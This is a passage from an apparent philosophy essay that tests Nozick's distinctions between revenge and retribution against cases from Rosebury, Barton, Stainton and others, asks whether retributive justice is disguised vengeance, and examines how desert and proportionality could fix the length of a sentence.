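Rosebury thinks Nozick's account is mostly convincing but "surely wrong" to tie revenge to pleasure. He describes a parent whose child has been murdered and who wants only to end the murderer's life because she finds his existence intolerable. She takes no pleasure in killing him and doesn't care what he feels. She acts to relieve her own pain and to vindicate her child. Most people would readily call this revenge, and the example is not a strange one.

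One could weaken Nozick's claim to Stainton's, that revenge yields enjoyment in the ideal case, which allows for joyless avengers. Barton doubts that pleasure is even typical, and lists other things an avenger may feel, such as relief that the anger is over, recovered self-respect, or satisfaction at having done a duty. In support, he cites laboratory experiments in which people gave what they believed were electric shocks. Those whom the experimenters had deliberately annoyed raised the shocks by only a level or two. This is some evidence against general sadism, but the experimenters measured how strong a shock people chose, not whether they enjoyed giving it, so we can learn little from the results about an avenger's feelings towards a man who has broken his jaw.

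Pleasure in suffering can also be difficult to tell from pleasure at justice being done. If the attacker fell from a ladder, a neighbour who wanted him to suffer would be pleased, but one who wanted him punished would probably feel that something was still missing. When a court sends the attacker to prison, both neighbours get what they want and may look equally happy.

Pleasure is not sufficient for revenge. Stainton's counterexample is a game in which players can cooperate or cheat, and one player has a policy of cheating anyone who cheats him. He resents being cheated and relishes the prospect of the other player's loss, but he follows the policy because it will bring him the best results over the whole game. Stainton says the player isn't seeking revenge, whatever he feels, because his actual reason for harming the cheat is the wrong sort of reason for revenge.

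### General principles

Nozick says that whether an avenger acts depends on how he feels at the time. The Highlanders whom Barton describes, quoting the ethnographer Margaret Hasluck, did not fit this description. They disgraced a man who was slow to kill his enemy. His hosts filled his coffee cup only halfway and passed it under their left arm or leg before giving it to him, and his daughter could not marry into a good family. Such a man had to take revenge whether he felt like it or not, and the same rule applied to every man in the community.

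Nozick could fairly answer that the generality belongs to Highland custom and not to revenge itself. But then we can't tell whether an act is revenge by asking whether the person followed a general rule. Punishing without a general rule isn't necessarily revenge either. A king who punishes one thief and ignores the next because his mood has changed is arbitrary, but he isn't avenging anything if neither theft affected him.

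Barton offers Batman as another example of retribution without generality. Batman may bring two criminals to justice today and go fishing tomorrow without owing anyone an explanation. This example is less damaging than it looks, because Nozick requires only that the punisher accept that there are general principles. While fishing, Batman can still agree that tomorrow's criminals deserve punishment. Barton complains that being committed to the existence of a principle makes no proper sense, but it seems to mean something fairly ordinary. A person who says that the attacker deserves two years must admit that anyone who did the same thing in the same circumstances deserves two years too, even if he doesn't intend to act on it.

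### An uneven comparison

Barton's more general complaint about the list is that Nozick builds principles of justice into retribution, such as the requirement that punishment answer a wrong and be in proportion to it, but leaves them out of revenge. Nozick is therefore comparing just retribution with all revenge, just or unjust, so retribution comes out better. Barton thinks a fair comparison would put the principles into both or into neither. He adds that Nozick's method leaves some punishments unclassified. If a court punishes a man far more than he deserves, the sentence can't be retribution on Nozick's account, because it is out of proportion, and it can't be revenge, because it isn't personal.

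The philosopher Leo Zaibert, whom Levy quotes, similarly objects that writers can present punishment as justice and revenge as barbarism only by stipulating that punishment is just and revenge is not.

Nozick's defenders can say that retribution is an attempt to meet a standard, so a court's excessive sentence is still retribution even though it fails to meet that standard, much as an inaccurate map is still a map. But an avenger can attempt to meet the same standard, and sometimes he meets it when a court does not.

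The table below lists the results. The last column applies if the neighbour on the stairs breaks one jaw and does nothing else.

| Proposed mark of revenge | Revenge without the mark | The mark without revenge | The neighbour on the stairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| It answers a mere injury or slight | A parent kills her child's murderer | A court executes parents for hiding their son | Absent: he answers a wrong |
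| It has no internal limit | The shopkeepers repay damage exactly | A city hangs pickpockets to frighten others | Absent, if one jaw was all he thought due |
| It is personal | Disputed: the furious stranger | Disputed: the victim who feels no anger | Present |
| It takes pleasure in suffering | Rosebury's bereaved parent | Stainton's hot-blooded player | Unknown: he may feel only relief |
| It follows no general principle | The Highlander whose community requires revenge | A king punishes thieves according to his mood | Absent, if he would accept the same treatment for breaking someone's jaw |

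Four of the features are neither necessary nor sufficient. The personal tie is a better candidate, because competent writers disagree about the cases against it. It is also the only feature that the neighbour certainly has.

### Definitions that contradict one another

If the list doesn't separate revenge from retribution, a direct definition of revenge might, but the available definitions disagree about quite basic cases. Rosebury reports that Barton, in his later book *Getting Even* (1999), says revenge logically requires a judgement of moral wrong, and that anyone who seeks it without the kind of moral justification people give for punishment is at best confused or badly socialised. Suzanne Uniacke, in *Why Is Revenge Wrong?* (2000), defines revenge as payback for an injury simply as an injury, and reserves "vengeance" for retaliation that appeals to a moral judgement.

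The neighbour on the stairs, who says that the attacker wronged him and deserved this, is taking revenge by Barton's definition. Uniacke calls this vengeance and distinguishes it from revenge. The convict who wants to hurt a judge he admits was fair is seeking revenge in Uniacke's sense but not in Barton's. Part of this is only a disagreement about words, as Rosebury says. It isn't accidental, though, because Barton's definition makes revenge easier to defend and Uniacke's makes it easier to explain why revenge is wrong.

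The criminal lawyer Jeremy Horder reserves the word "revenge" for killing that is cold-blooded or at least coolly premeditated. Rosebury describes a case that Horder discusses, in which a man rushed upstairs and beat his neighbour to death with a chair leg after the neighbour had repeatedly flooded his flat. Horder says that the man acted in outrage, not revenge. Rosebury observes that people don't ordinarily restrict the word this way. Those who advise that revenge is best served cold must think that others are inclined to take it in anger.

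Philosophers also disagree about who the target can be. C. L. Ten, who endorsed Nozick's list, proposed adding that avengers sometimes knowingly harm an innocent person close to the offender, while those who exact retribution never do. Rosebury's definition rules this out. Under it, a neighbour who knowingly broke the jaw of the attacker's innocent brother would not be taking revenge, or would be taking it only in a misdirected form. Barton says that Ten has overlooked societies that hold whole families responsible. In Maori tradition, if a member of one family insults a member of another, the insulted family may seek redress from any member of the offending family, and nobody involved regards the target as innocent. Stainton thinks the answer depends partly on what the avenger believes. The neighbour is seeking revenge if he thinks the brother shares the blame, but otherwise he is just taking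 his anger out on someone.

Rosebury tries to avoid these quarrels by defining revenge broadly, as any deliberate injury to another person out of resentment of an injury that person did to the avenger or to someone else. It may be impassioned or calm, proportionate or excessive, and the avenger need not think the original act was wrong. He gives nearly the same definition in *Respect for Just Revenge*.

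Rosebury's definition is close to the starting definition of revenge, and it covers the bereaved parent, the shopkeepers and the Highlander who resents his enemy. The word "resentment" is a weak point, because Barton thinks that people resent only what they consider unfair. If he is right, everyone who meets Rosebury's broad definition has already judged that someone did wrong, and the definition becomes similar to Barton's. The convict seems to resent a sentence that he admits was fair, which would count against Barton's view, but Barton could reply that deep down the convict doesn't believe it was fair.

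A broad definition of revenge also covers a judge who gives the attacker exactly the sentence he deserves, but does so partly out of resentment of the neighbour's injury. Rosebury excludes this case by adding the word "private", which for him means without legal authority. This distinguishes the judge from the neighbour by their positions rather than by what either of them wanted.

### Seeking revenge and getting it

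Stainton doesn't try to give necessary and sufficient conditions for revenge. He suspects the only correct answer would be the useless one that getting revenge is necessary and sufficient for getting revenge. Instead, he describes its four parts: an agent, a recipient, the harm the agent thinks the recipient did to him, and the harm the agent intends in return. Harm to the agent's friends can count as harm to him.

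He then distinguishes seeking revenge, which is a state of mind, from getting it, which also depends on the world. The neighbour could seek revenge on the wrong man if he had not seen his attacker clearly, but he could not get revenge on someone who had not attacked him. He would also fail if he burned down the attacker's house and the attacker had wanted a fire so he could claim the insurance. No one can get revenge by luck, either. In another of Stainton's cases, a man resolved to kill his uncle is so distracted by the thought that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. His wish for revenge causes the death, but not in the right way.

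So nobody can get revenge without seeking it, but Stainton thinks we can't explain what it is to seek revenge without mentioning revenge itself. Describing the avenger's emotions isn't enough, because the hot-blooded player also feels harmed, becomes angry and looks forward to getting even, yet he isn't seeking revenge. It would help to require that anger produced the avenger's intention, but the anger must be allowed to fade, because people can take revenge long after they have calmed down. Worse, it must be the right kind of anger, and Stainton sees no way to say which kind that is except that it goes with seeking revenge. Aristotle, whom he quotes, defines anger as a painful desire for revenge.

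Stainton argues that nobody can seek revenge without having the concept of revenge, just as nobody can intend to bid three no trump in bridge without having the concept of that bid. A fish may be able to harm another animal because that animal harmed it, but the fish isn't avenging itself. Nations and corporations seek revenge only in a loose sense, unless they can literally have intentions and concepts. Someone may, however, seek revenge without realising it. In Stainton's example, a teacher gives low marks to students who complained about her. She tells herself that she wants them to work harder, but she has the concept of revenge and part of her is acting on it.

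The circle is less of a problem than it sounds, because a definition of revenge that uses the word "revenge" can still show how the parts of revenge fit together, though it would not help someone who didn't already understand the word. The comparison with bridge is more doubtful, because a bid exists only under the rules of bridge, and it isn't obvious that hurting people back depends on rules in the same way. We can also partly avoid the circle by asking what the neighbour would want if the facts were different. Would he be content if the attacker received the same injury from someone else, or for some other offence? Would he want the attacker hurt just as much if the victim had been a stranger? We could learn a good deal about his reason for acting from the answers, and we could describe them without using the word "revenge".

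### Can a cluster of marks replace a definition?

Wittgenstein's remarks about games suggest a different way to use Nozick's list. Perhaps no single mark is decisive, and an act is revenge when it has enough of them. Many useful concepts may work like this, and the approach handles easy cases well. If a man maims someone over a joke, enjoys it and would never grant anyone else the same right, his act has all five marks, while a judge's ordinary sentence has none.

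However, counting the marks of revenge does not reliably identify it. The bereaved parent answers a terrible wrong, takes one life for one life, feels no pleasure, and may well think that any parent in her position could do the same. She has only one of the five marks, the personal tie, but she is plainly taking revenge. A prison guard, by contrast, might beat inmates savagely for trivial breaches of the rules, enjoy their pain, and pick them according to his mood, though none of them has done anything to him or to anyone he cares about. He has the other four marks, but most people would call him cruel, not vengeful.

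Giving the marks different weights doesn't rescue the count. Suppose that an act is revenge when its total weight reaches some threshold *t*. To classify both people correctly, we need

weight of the personal tie ≥ *t* > combined weight of the other four marks

But then an act reaches the threshold if and only if it has a personal tie. The other four marks never affect the result, so the cluster reduces to a one-line definition, more or less Barton's.

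The cluster works better if resentment replaces pleasure. The parent then has two marks, the tie and the resentment, which together can reach the threshold even if neither could alone. The guard has no resentment and still falls short. The other marks now matter in cases such as the victim who feels no anger. But to choose exact weights we would need cases whose answers people already agree on, and Barton and Stainton disagree about that victim. The marks also overlap. Stainton notes that proportion and generality are connected, since nobody who punishes on general principles would want everyone to punish out of proportion. Including both may therefore count one thing twice.

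Stainton divides "getting even" into four kinds, according to whether the person is responding to a harm or a wrong and whether he means to respond in proportion. People disagree about which of the four count as "revenge", and Stainton doesn't think further thought experiments would settle it. He thinks it matters more to know which kind we are dealing with. That seems right, and it is a reason to consider each feature separately instead of adding them up.

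Whether an act is revenge is a separate question from whether it is wrong. Rosebury imagines being punched in the face for no good reason by a man called Dave, and punching him back equally hard. This is revenge, but Dave can't consistently complain about it, since he has just broken the rule he would have to appeal to. Rosebury calls the return punch just in a minimal sense. It would be just in an emphatic sense only if Dave deserved it and somebody had a duty to give it to him. Most people would still say the return punch was wrong, but Rosebury thinks such revenge can earn a certain "non-moral respect" even from people who rightly condemn it.

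The same caution applies to the ten-year sentence. The neighbour who asks for it is the victim himself, which counts as a personal tie, and he may be full of resentment. But someone who thinks ten years is too long for a broken jaw would still think so if a stranger had proposed it calmly and on principle.

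## Is retributive justice a form of revenge?

Some philosophers claim that even the right sentence from a fair court is a form of revenge. If so, retributivists are defending something most of them say they reject.

### Vengeance as the source of desert

The charge that retributive justice is revenge starts from the same feeling that makes retributivism attractive. In the island case, the judge would gain nothing practical by sending the rapist to a real prison instead of a beach. Many people still feel that he belongs in prison, and retributivists conclude that the remaining reason is that he deserves it. But the case doesn't rule out anger as the source of that feeling. Someone who feels that the man must not get away with it may be responding to what he deserves, or may simply want him to suffer.

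Levy thinks the wish for revenge comes before retributive justice. In *Why Retributivism Needs Consequentialism*, he asks why retributivists care so much that criminals get what they deserve. They can't answer that retributive justice requires it if they simply mean by this that criminals should get what they deserve. Nor can they say that they want everyone to get what they deserve, because hardly anybody is outraged when an exceptionally good person goes unrewarded, and no state has an equivalent of the criminal courts for finding and rewarding such people. Levy attributes their concern to a desire for vengeance. When someone injures us without excuse, we feel anger, resentment and sometimes humiliation, and hurting the offender brings relief. Without this psychology, he says, retributive justice would not be justice.

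The comparison with rewards is weaker evidence than it looks. Levy himself gives practical reasons why states punish more than they reward. Good acts far outnumber crimes and are harder to identify, so rewarding them all would cost too much. People feel more strongly about unpunished crimes than about unrewarded virtue, but a retributivist can explain this without appealing to a desire for revenge, because a crime violates someone's rights, while an unthanked hero has usually lost only some praise.

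Levy also has to account for people like Nelson Mandela, who spent 27 years in prison without speaking vengefully of his captors. He replies that stronger impulses can override vengeance and that people can unlearn it, which he takes as proof that they once had the instinct. Since he can explain the absence of vengeance in these ways, it is hard to say what behaviour would count against his theory.

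The German philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche had a much lower opinion of these feelings, which he called *ressentiment*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Michael Moore's description of them as a "witches' brew" that includes resentment, fear, cowardice, cruelty, envy and self-deception. On this view, people who want the rapist in a real prison may be indulging their own cruelty and calling it justice.

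By contrast, Levy thinks that vengeful reactions to serious crimes show how highly we value the victims. His example is Michelle Knight, who was held captive in Cleveland for eleven years by Ariel Castro and told him in court that his hell was just beginning. Levy says that a governor who wrote such things to a defiant mayor would lose his career, but very few people would condemn Knight. So he and Nietzsche could agree that vengeance lies behind retribution and still disagree about whether this discredits retribution.

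Moore appeals to people's instinctive beliefs. He describes several atrocious crimes and suggests that most readers will judge that some punishment is warranted. Rosebury tried this on himself with the case of a man who raped and murdered a woman and drowned her three small children. He wanted the man "obliterated from the universe" and didn't care whether there was a trial first. His reaction changed once he thought about a legal process, but he also began to think about deterrence, reform and incapacitation. One person's reaction is little evidence of how others would react, but it shows that a strong feeling about a crime need not be a feeling that punishment is deserved.

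### Doubts about a sharp division

Even without Levy's psychology, one can doubt that punishment and revenge are very different. Leo Zaibert, who objected that writers simply define punishment as just, also argues in *Punishment and Revenge* (2006), which Levy quotes, that avengers can be restrained. He adds that punishers can have base emotions too, or exaggerate their concern for justice until they corrupt it.

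Davis, in *Punishment Theory's Golden Half Century*, replies that Zaibert links punishment with revenge only by defining punishment too loosely. Zaibert's definition allows punishment in a state of nature, where there is no government. Davis says the word "punishment" was legal, or at least institutional, in origin, and that punishment in a state of nature makes no more sense than a tax bill there. But the origin of a word can't settle much. Even if Davis is right and the neighbour who breaks his attacker's jaw on the stairs has not *punished* him, he has still inflicted an injury that the attacker may deserve, and we still need to know what was wrong with that.

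Kaufman thinks that retributivists have put their ingenuity into the wrong problem. In *Revenge as the Dark Double of Retributive Punishment* (2016), he argues that revenge and retribution are essentially continuous, and that the real question is what could make it right to harm someone because he has done wrong. If nothing could, it would not help to show that judges are calmer than avengers. Kaufman's own answer is the defence of honour, which he considers the only plausible moral basis for either practice. (He rejects deterrence as a legitimate aim of both.)

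Kaufman's question is a good one, but honour is easier to apply to revenge than to courts. The blow may have humiliated the neighbour, and he may feel that leaving it unanswered would humiliate him further. It is less obvious whose honour a court defends when it imprisons a man for killing a hermit nobody knew. One could say it defends the hermit's honour, but that sounds very like the philosopher Jean Hampton's view that retribution reaffirms the victim's value, which she used to distinguish retribution from revenge.

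### Why the origin of a belief doesn't settle its truth

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Moore answers the charge by arguing that there could be a retributive reason to punish a wrongdoer even if nobody wanted revenge. Suppose the neighbour forgives his attacker and nobody else is angry. Nobody wants revenge, but a retributivist will still say that the attacker deserves his two years. Retribution and revenge must therefore be different reasons for harming him, since one can exist without the other.

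The legal scholar George Fletcher similarly says that retributivism is no more the same as revenge than love is the same as lust. The Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen, whom Rosebury quotes, used almost the same comparison to link the two. He said that criminal justice stands to vengeance as marriage stands to sexual desire, meaning that it gives a legitimate passion its proper form. Fletcher is right that retributivism and revenge are different, but this doesn't show that Stephen was wrong to trace the demand for punishment to the desire for vengeance.

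Moore and Fletcher can accept Stephen's account of the motive, because a belief with a disreputable origin may still be true. A man who dislikes his waiter may check the bill out of spite and find a mistake, which he can prove by showing the addition. A retributivist who relies only on the island case, however, has only the feeling that the rapist should go to prison. If resentment would produce that feeling whether or not the rapist deserved prison, the feeling is poor evidence that he does.

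The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts this limit and says that retributive justice needs support from other deeply held moral principles. So Moore and Fletcher have a good answer to the claim that retribution is revenge, but they have not removed Nietzsche's suspicion about why people find retribution convincing. Levy also grants that vengeance could motivate punishment without justifying it, and he argues for the justification separately.

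### An avenger who does exactly what is deserved

Rosebury raises a problem that doesn't depend on anyone's psychology. His example is punching Dave back, but the neighbour's case raises the same problem. Suppose the attacker deserves exactly a broken jaw, and the neighbour finds the right man, breaks his jaw once, and goes home. Most people would say the neighbour acted wrongly, and Rosebury asks why, since the attacker, like Dave, is in no position to complain.

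We could condemn the neighbour by saying that it is wrong to hurt a wrongdoer merely in return for what he did, but we would then have to give up retributivism. If the neighbour needs some greater good, such as preventing further attacks, to justify making the attacker suffer, then so does a court that imprisons the attacker merely because he deserves it.

Or perhaps it is right for somebody to hurt the attacker, but not for the neighbour to do it. The usual objections to private revenge are that avengers go too far, that the people they hurt hit back, and that a society which encouraged revenge would be a nightmare. The first does not apply here, because the neighbour did not go too far. The other two concern consequences, and a pure retributivist says that giving wrongdoers what they deserve is right whatever the consequences. He therefore needs to find something in retributive justice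 itself that forbids private revenge, and Rosebury doubts that anyone has found it.

A retributivist can reply that the neighbour did nothing unjust. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers hold that in principle anyone may punish a person who has forfeited his right not to be punished, and that any limits on who may punish him come from political morality. Some retributivists also think that whatever a vigilante does to a wrongdoer should count towards the wrongdoer's punishment. If so, the court should shorten the attacker's sentence to allow for his broken jaw. This position is consistent, but a retributivist who takes it gives up the contrast between justice and private revenge that most retributivists want to keep.

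They can also weigh justice against other goods. Rosebury, in *The Intrinsic Good of Justice*, distinguishes three views of how much justice matters: it outweighs any amount of suffering, it only breaks ties, or it outweighs some suffering but not all. He thinks almost all modern retributivists hold the last view. They can say that the neighbour achieved something good by giving the attacker what he deserved, but did too much harm to public order, so his act was both just and wrong. Rosebury argues that anyone who defines justice as deserved punishment should accept that a just act can be wrong, even if that sounds odd. This view also undermines the slogan "justice, not revenge", because the neighbour's act was both justice and revenge.

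A third response is that someone can deserve something that nobody has the right to give them. The legal scholar David Dolinko illustrates this with an unfair will, much like the one that favoured the vicious grandchild. The better heir deserves a larger share, but nobody may take the other heir's property to give it to him. Similarly, the attacker might deserve a broken jaw even though the neighbour had no right to break it. This would explain the neighbour's mistake without appealing to consequences. But Dolinko meant his example as an objection to retributivism, and if desert alone doesn't authorise the neighbour to punish, it doesn't authorise a judge either.

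### An authorised and impartial punisher

Rosebury points out that *Pursuing Justice not Revenge*, Amnesty International's statement after the attacks of 11 September 2001, never explains the difference between the two. It describes justice mainly as fair procedure, but it also calls for bringing the attackers to justice. This must mean something more, since fair procedures apply to innocent people too. The natural way to combine these ideas is to say that justice requires deserved punishment from an authorised and impartial punisher. The neighbour is neither authorised nor impartial, so his revenge would fail this test even if it were exactly as severe as the offender deserved. Philosophers have given different reasons for accepting the test.

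John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, held that without a government everyone may punish offenders, but only in proportion and as "calm reason and conscience" dictate. People who form a state transfer this right to it. In the version of this theory that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, they keep the right only for minor punishments or for cases where the state fails to act. On this theory, the neighbour is at fault for taking back a power he gave away. This could be wrong whatever the consequences, much as breaking a promise can be. But few people have ever agreed to this transfer, and if the neighbour did, he broke an agreement with his fellow citizens, not with the attacker. Jeremy Horder says that decent people regard themselves as having surrendered the right to retaliate. Rosebury makes the related objection that this describes what modern states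 claim but doesn't give a reason from retributive justice for accepting the claim.

Immanuel Kant held that a court must determine the penalty, not private judgement. One reason is that a victim is likely to misjudge what his attacker deserves. This doesn't show that the neighbour did anything wrong, because he happened to judge correctly. But Kant's requirement suggests a better argument. If a court convicted a guilty man by tossing a coin, he would have a fair complaint even though the verdict was correct. The attacker could similarly complain that nobody heard his side before the neighbour hit him. He might have had an excuse that the neighbour knew nothing about, and it was only luck that he didn't. This explains what was wrong with the neighbour's act without relying on its consequences, but it would not work against an avenger who had heard the whole defence first.

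G. W. F. Hegel contrasted revenge, the act of one person's "subjective will", with the judgement of a court, which ideally expresses the universal will of the law. Rosebury thinks this only describes the avenger's choice to follow his own judgement instead of the law. It doesn't show that the avenger's act is unjust, unless "just" already means "authorised by law".

The philosopher Antony Duff offers a more promising reason. He thinks that only the state, speaking for the whole community, can properly punish crimes, and he rejects even a leftover right to vigilante punishment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also denies that a wrongdoer can pre-empt the state by imposing hardships on himself, unless he has also faced public criticism and ostracism. If the attacker deserves the community's condemnation, Rosebury's puzzle doesn't arise, because the neighbour can condemn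 him only in his own name and so can't give him exactly what he deserves.

Duff's approach also explains the island case differently. The judge who sends the rapist to the beach publicly condemns him while letting him know that the condemnation is a sham. But accepting this explanation would require a major concession from a pure retributivist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups Duff with philosophers who hold that wrongdoers deserve censure but doubt that they deserve the hard treatment that comes with it. On such a view, prison needs a further justification, either as a way of preventing crime or of giving the censure its meaning.

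### A vengeful court

A court can have the authority to punish without being impartial. Suppose the judge and jury are furious on the neighbour's behalf. They follow every rule, hear the whole defence, and give the attacker three years, the longest of the usual sentences, where a calmer court would have given him two. The third year seems to come from their anger and not from anything he did, so authority alone doesn't seem to be enough to make a punishment justice rather than revenge.

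Requiring impartiality deals with this case, but it brings back the question of motive, which the appeal to institutions seemed to avoid. We can partly answer that question by asking whether the court would have given three years to anyone who did the same thing to a victim it cared less about. If not, it is acting on a personal tie, much as an avenger does. But a court that was equally furious with every defendant would also pass this test, so the test can detect favouritism but not vengefulness in general.

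Courts that hear victim-impact statements, in which victims describe what a crime did to them, face a milder form of the same problem. Levy reports that some critics call these statements "institutionalized revenge". They say the statements play on the emotions of judges and juries and may describe harm that the offender could not have foreseen. Defenders reply that the statements are evidence of harm, like a doctor's report. Rosebury cites a British pilot scheme in which victims gave expressive reasons for taking part, such as letting the judge know what they had suffered, in 60 per cent of cases. They gave practical reasons, such as affecting the sentence, in 55 per cent, so some gave both. These figures cover what victims hoped for and not what judges did, and a victim can seek revenge through a court without the sentence being revenge.

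### Where there are no courts

If only an authorised court can do justice, people without courts can't do it at all. Barton quotes the anthropologist Christopher Boehm on the tribes of Montenegro, which had no specialised police, judges or prisons. Feuds were dangerous and expensive, and the fear of starting one discouraged people from harming others. It would be strange to tell a man there who had killed his brother's murderer that he should have gone to court. Locke would allow him to punish the murderer if he did so calmly and proportionately.

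A defender of the institutional answer could count the customs of the feud as an institution. Custom would then authorise the man to kill his brother's murderer, but the killing would still be revenge. So the appeal to institutions either implies that no justice was possible in such a society or no longer separates justice from revenge.

The traditional Maori practice of *utu* raises a further difficulty. Barton explains that utu means something like repayment, and that people used it to restore the balance between themselves and outsiders. A gift, an insulting song or an act of revenge could all count as utu, depending on what had upset the balance. An injury reduced a tribe's *mana*, the prestige and power it needed to flourish, and repayment restored that mana. Mana resembles the honour that Kaufman treats as the basis of both revenge and punishment.

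The pursuit of mana could lead to revenge far out of proportion to the offence. Barton retells a story from a 1965 book in which the Okahu people avenged an insult by piling dry fern around the Titahi people's sleeping-house at night and setting it alight, killing everyone. He says that a severe response brought a tribe more mana, and that destroying a rival also brought it land and security. He argues that such revenge was rational for the tribe, though he accepts that it may be morally indefensible by modern standards. A single story is weak evidence of how the Maori usually behaved. But if it is accurate, custom authorised a massacre that the victims could not have deserved. Authority is therefore not enough for justice, and the lack of a court was not the main thing wrong with the attack.

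### Revenge under legal control

Barton thinks that revenge can be a form of justice and that courts should make room for it. The English philosopher Francis Bacon called revenge "a kind of wild justice" which the law ought to weed out, but Barton wants the law to weed out only the wildness. He complains that courts reduce victims and accused people to bystanders in their own conflict, and he would give them an active part in resolving it. Victims could seek apologies, compensation and, within legal limits, retributive punishment of the person who wronged them.

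Levy supports part of this case. He argues that excess and mistaken targets are objections only to bad revenge, and that many acts of revenge end a quarrel without provoking another. If Barton's proposal worked, an authorised institution would provide revenge, so nobody could conclude that a punishment was not revenge just because an institution was involved.

The main difficulty is equal treatment. Suppose two men each break someone's jaw, in the same way and with the same state of mind. One victim forgives his attacker, while the other wants the longest prison sentence the law allows. If the victims' wishes affect the sentences, two men who deserve the same punishment will get different ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes vengeance as centred on the victim and retribution as centred on the wrongdoer. A retributive sentence depends on what the wrongdoer did, so it should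 stay the same even if the victim forgives him.

Barton could let victims speak, receive apologies and negotiate compensation without letting them change the sentence. An unforgiving victim might then not get his revenge. Or the law could let victims choose any sentence the offender could deserve. A victim's wishes could then make a difference of two years if his attacker could deserve anything from one to three years for breaking his jaw, but no difference if the attacker could deserve only exactly two.

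## Can desert settle how much punishment is just?

Desert might set the attacker's sentence at exactly two years, or it might only narrow it to between one and three. The internal limit looks like the easiest of Nozick's five distinctions to compute, because it seems to need only a function that takes a wrong and returns a penalty.

### An eye for an eye

One old function of this kind is *lex talionis*, Latin for the law of retaliation, which requires the punishment to repay the wrong in kind. Exodus phrases it as "an eye for an eye, a tooth for a tooth", though some Biblical scholars read the words symbolically. The rule gives an exact punishment for the man who broke his neighbour's jaw, which is to have his own jaw broken. Aristotle's objections to the Pythagorean version apply here too, and the rule also fails for whole classes of crime.

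If a man swings a hammer at his neighbour's head and misses, he does no harm that a court could return, and swinging a hammer at him and deliberately missing would make no sense as a punishment. Walker (1999), in *Even More Varieties of Retribution*, points out that the idea of repayment doesn't fit the common view that failed attempts, conspiracies and reckless driving deserve punishment. Fraud does cause a loss, but repaying it in kind is too lenient. A swindler who has to give up the $10,000 he took is back where he started, so if the police catch only half of all swindlers, fraud is still profitable on average. It is hard to say what punishment would match perjury or spying, and a court can't take four lives from a man who has killed four people. A state could torture and rape someone who had done this to many victims, but hardly anybody thinks it should.

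Kant tried to repair the rule by looking at what a crime means instead of what it physically does. A thief makes everyone's property insecure, so he loses all security in his own. He then owns nothing and must live at the state's expense, which reduces him to the position of a slave, for a time or permanently, as the state sees fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to the Notion of Retributive Proportionality* objects that this is far too harsh. Kant's version also leaves the length of the punishment to the state, although the rule was supposed to determine it.

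The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron suggests that a punishment should have some or all of the characteristics that made the offence wrong. If the attack was wrong because the attacker took control of the victim's life, then prison has that characteristic, even if it lasts only a weekend. If it was wrong because of the pain and the three months of lost work, the rule again implies breaking the attacker's jaw. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the rule tends to become either too vague to be useful or too specific to be plausible.

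### Ranking without amounts

When retributivists cannot rely on repayment in kind, they usually appeal to proportionality, which has two senses. Ordinal proportionality requires heavier penalties for worse wrongs and equal penalties for equal wrongs. Cardinal proportionality requires the absolute amount of a penalty to fit the wrong.

People seem to be fairly good at ranking wrongs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites research by Paul Robinson and Robert Kurzban, who found that people from many backgrounds agree surprisingly well on how to rank thefts, assaults and deceptions, even when the differences are slight. One pair of thefts differed mainly in whether the thief walked into an open garage or broke into a locked house. This agreement makes such rankings look less arbitrary, though it doesn't prove them correct.

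Wrongs of different kinds are hard to compare because their gravity depends on both the harm and the wrongdoer's culpability, and there is no agreed way to combine the two. Hart asked whether negligently causing the destruction of a city is worse than intentionally wounding a single policeman. Philosophers also disagree about whether harm counts at all. Some think that only what a person intended or risked matters, which would make swinging a hammer at someone and missing as bad as hitting them.

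Suppose that we have nevertheless settled the ranking of four offences. (The penalties in this table are invented.)

| Offence | First list | First list times five | Compressed list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoplifting | 1 month | 5 months | 40 years |
| Burglary | 6 months | 2½ years | 41 years |
| Breaking a jaw | 2 years | 10 years | 42 years |
| Murder | 15 years | 75 years | 60 years |

All three lists rank the offences in the same order, so all three satisfy ordinal proportionality. The second list includes the neighbour's ten years, so he can accept ordinal proportionality and still demand that sentence, as long as he is willing to multiply everyone else's by five as well.

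Suppose a function *p* gives each offence a penalty, with *p*(A) > *p*(B) whenever A is worse than B and *p*(A) = *p*(B) whenever they are equally bad. If *f* is any strictly increasing function, then *f*(*p*) meets the same conditions. Ranking offences by how bad they are therefore determines which of two penalties must be larger, but not how much larger, or how large either should be.

### Anchors

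Almost nobody would accept the compressed list, or a scale that ran from a $1 fine for littering to a $100 fine for murder. So desert seems to have some cardinal content. But these examples show only that grave wrongs deserve heavy penalties and minor wrongs light ones, not whether a particular crime deserves two years in prison or ten.

One proposal is to fix a few penalties as anchors, somewhere within the acceptable bands, and to set the rest by ranking the crimes. Suppose a country gives one month for shoplifting and fifteen years for murder. Ranking alone would allow it to give fourteen years for burglary and fourteen and a half for breaking a jaw. To prevent such clustering, the criminologist Andrew von Hirsch and the legal scholar Andrew Ashworth would also use our sense of how much more serious one wrong is than another.

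Even this does not determine a sentence. Say we agree that breaking a jaw lies a third of the way from shoplifting to murder. If equal steps in gravity *add* equal amounts of prison, the sentence in months is

1 + ⅓ × (180 − 1) ≈ 61

or about five years. If equal steps in gravity *multiply* the sentence by equal amounts, it is

1 × 180^(⅓) ≈ 5.6

or less than six months. Both calculations respect the ranking, the anchors and the distances between the offences. We would also need to know the shape of the curve, and it is hard to see what fact about desert could reveal it. More anchors would narrow the difference, but with enough of them we would simply be listing the sentences we already believed in.

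A scale of this kind also applies only in the jurisdiction that chose the anchors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts this, but it fits badly with Feinberg's view that desert is prior to public institutions. If one country anchors murder at fifteen years and its neighbour at twenty-five, identical assaults will deserve different sentences in the two countries. A retributivist could say that both attackers deserve the same censure and that the two countries express it through different sentences. That sounds right for censure, but the attacker in the country with the higher anchor still spends longer in prison.

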